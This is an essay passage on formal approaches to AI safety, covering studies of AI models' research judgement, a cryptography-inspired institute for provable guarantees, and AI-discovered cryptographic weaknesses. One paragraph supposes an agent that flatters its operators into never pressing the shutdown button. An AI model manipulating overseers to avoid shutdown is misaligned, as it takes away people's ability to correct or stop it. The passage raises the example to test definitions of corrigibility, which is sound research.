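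Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured a related kind of judgement. They showed pairs of AI safety proposals to experienced researchers, let them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. A human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's margin over chance was little more than a third of the human's. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time.

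This is indirect evidence about definitions, because the proposals were for empirical studies and a model had written them. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark rewards agreement with established researchers, so if the field does share a mistaken set of concepts, the benchmark would penalise a model that rejected them.

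*IdeaTaste* (2026), a broader study, compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from literature available in 2025, with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. Experts rated both without knowing which was which, and the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chances of success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst. New definitions are ideas of this kind, although the experts might have underrated good ideas because they were unfamiliar.

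AI systems' research judgement could improve as quickly as their theorem proving has. But a halt would stop developers from training the more capable models that might have this judgement, so people would have to supply most of the definitions themselves. AI systems could help by looking for flaws in each proposed definition. For example, an agent that does nothing might meet a definition of corrigibility, as might an agent that flatters its operators into never pressing the shutdown button. A capable model may find such a flaw within hours. Researchers could then discard bad definitions much faster than before, though failing to find a flaw would not show that a definition was right.

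### An institute modelled on cryptography

Goldwasser now hopes to do for superintelligence what she and others did for encryption. She has founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team for the project. The institute is meant to produce precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with provable guarantees, and results about which goals are achievable and whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems.

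RESI's founders argue that testing finds failures but cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent. Encryption once had the same problem, when people built ciphers, broke them and patched them. Then researchers defined security in unexpected ways and invented tools that met those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI expects definitions and designs to develop together in the same way, and expects impossibility results to show when a problem needs to be reformulated. Thornley already uses his shutdown theorems this way.

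RESI says this approach "has to be" fast enough. It also argues that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people are asking the right questions, that AI tools can speed them up, and that partial results can improve current systems along the way. The history of cryptography supports the claim that foundational fields can move quickly. Researchers published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and within about ten years they had digital signatures, Goldwasser and Micali's definition and zero-knowledge proofs. But the urgency of a problem is not evidence that anyone can solve it quickly, and RESI had not yet settled the topics and leaders of its working groups.

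People also took much longer to trust these inventions than to make them. The institute points out that they have withstood decades of attack. An alignment theorem proved in the fifth year of a halt would have no such record.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

A proof in cryptography usually shows that one problem is as hard as another. Rabin's proof shows that a machine that can decrypt any message can also be used to factor numbers. To factor 77, for example, the user picks the number 10, squares it and gives the machine the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 produce 23 in this way: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing in the input shows which one the user picked, so half the time the machine answers 32 or 45. If it answers 45, the user subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it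 is because so many have tried and failed to find a fast method.

There is now more reason to doubt beliefs of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaws affect a scheme with a security proof. If they do, the proof may be correct but rest on a false assumption.

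A day earlier, Goldwasser (2026) had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling. She writes that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change in response to new discoveries. The article discloses her interest in the matter as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise write that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

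The episode partly supports the institute's model. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Eddy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*, reports that Claude discovered a theoretical quantum attack on two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Because cryptographers state their assumptions, they can find out which ones have failed and have alternatives ready. AI developers could similarly protect a system with several mechanisms that depend on unrelated assumptions.

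The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Cryptographers assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and anyone can test that by trying to solve them. The theorems about shutdown assume something about what a network has learned, which researchers can test only on the networks they have. When a cipher fails, people can lose secrets and money, but they usually have time to replace it. They may not have that time if an advanced AI system fails.

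The weaknesses also came to light only after years of use, when researchers began testing more capable AI models. During a halt, researchers could test an alignment theorem's assumptions only on the models they already had, and an assumption that held for those models might still fail for stronger ones.

Theorems whose assumptions don't depend on how capable the system is would avoid this problem, and cryptography has such a theorem. A one-time pad combines each message with a random key of the same length, and no eavesdropper can learn anything from the result beyond the message's length, however intelligent they are or fast their computers. This holds only if the users keep the key secret and never reuse it. In the 1940s, Soviet suppliers issued some pages of key twice, which allowed American codebreakers to read some of the messages.
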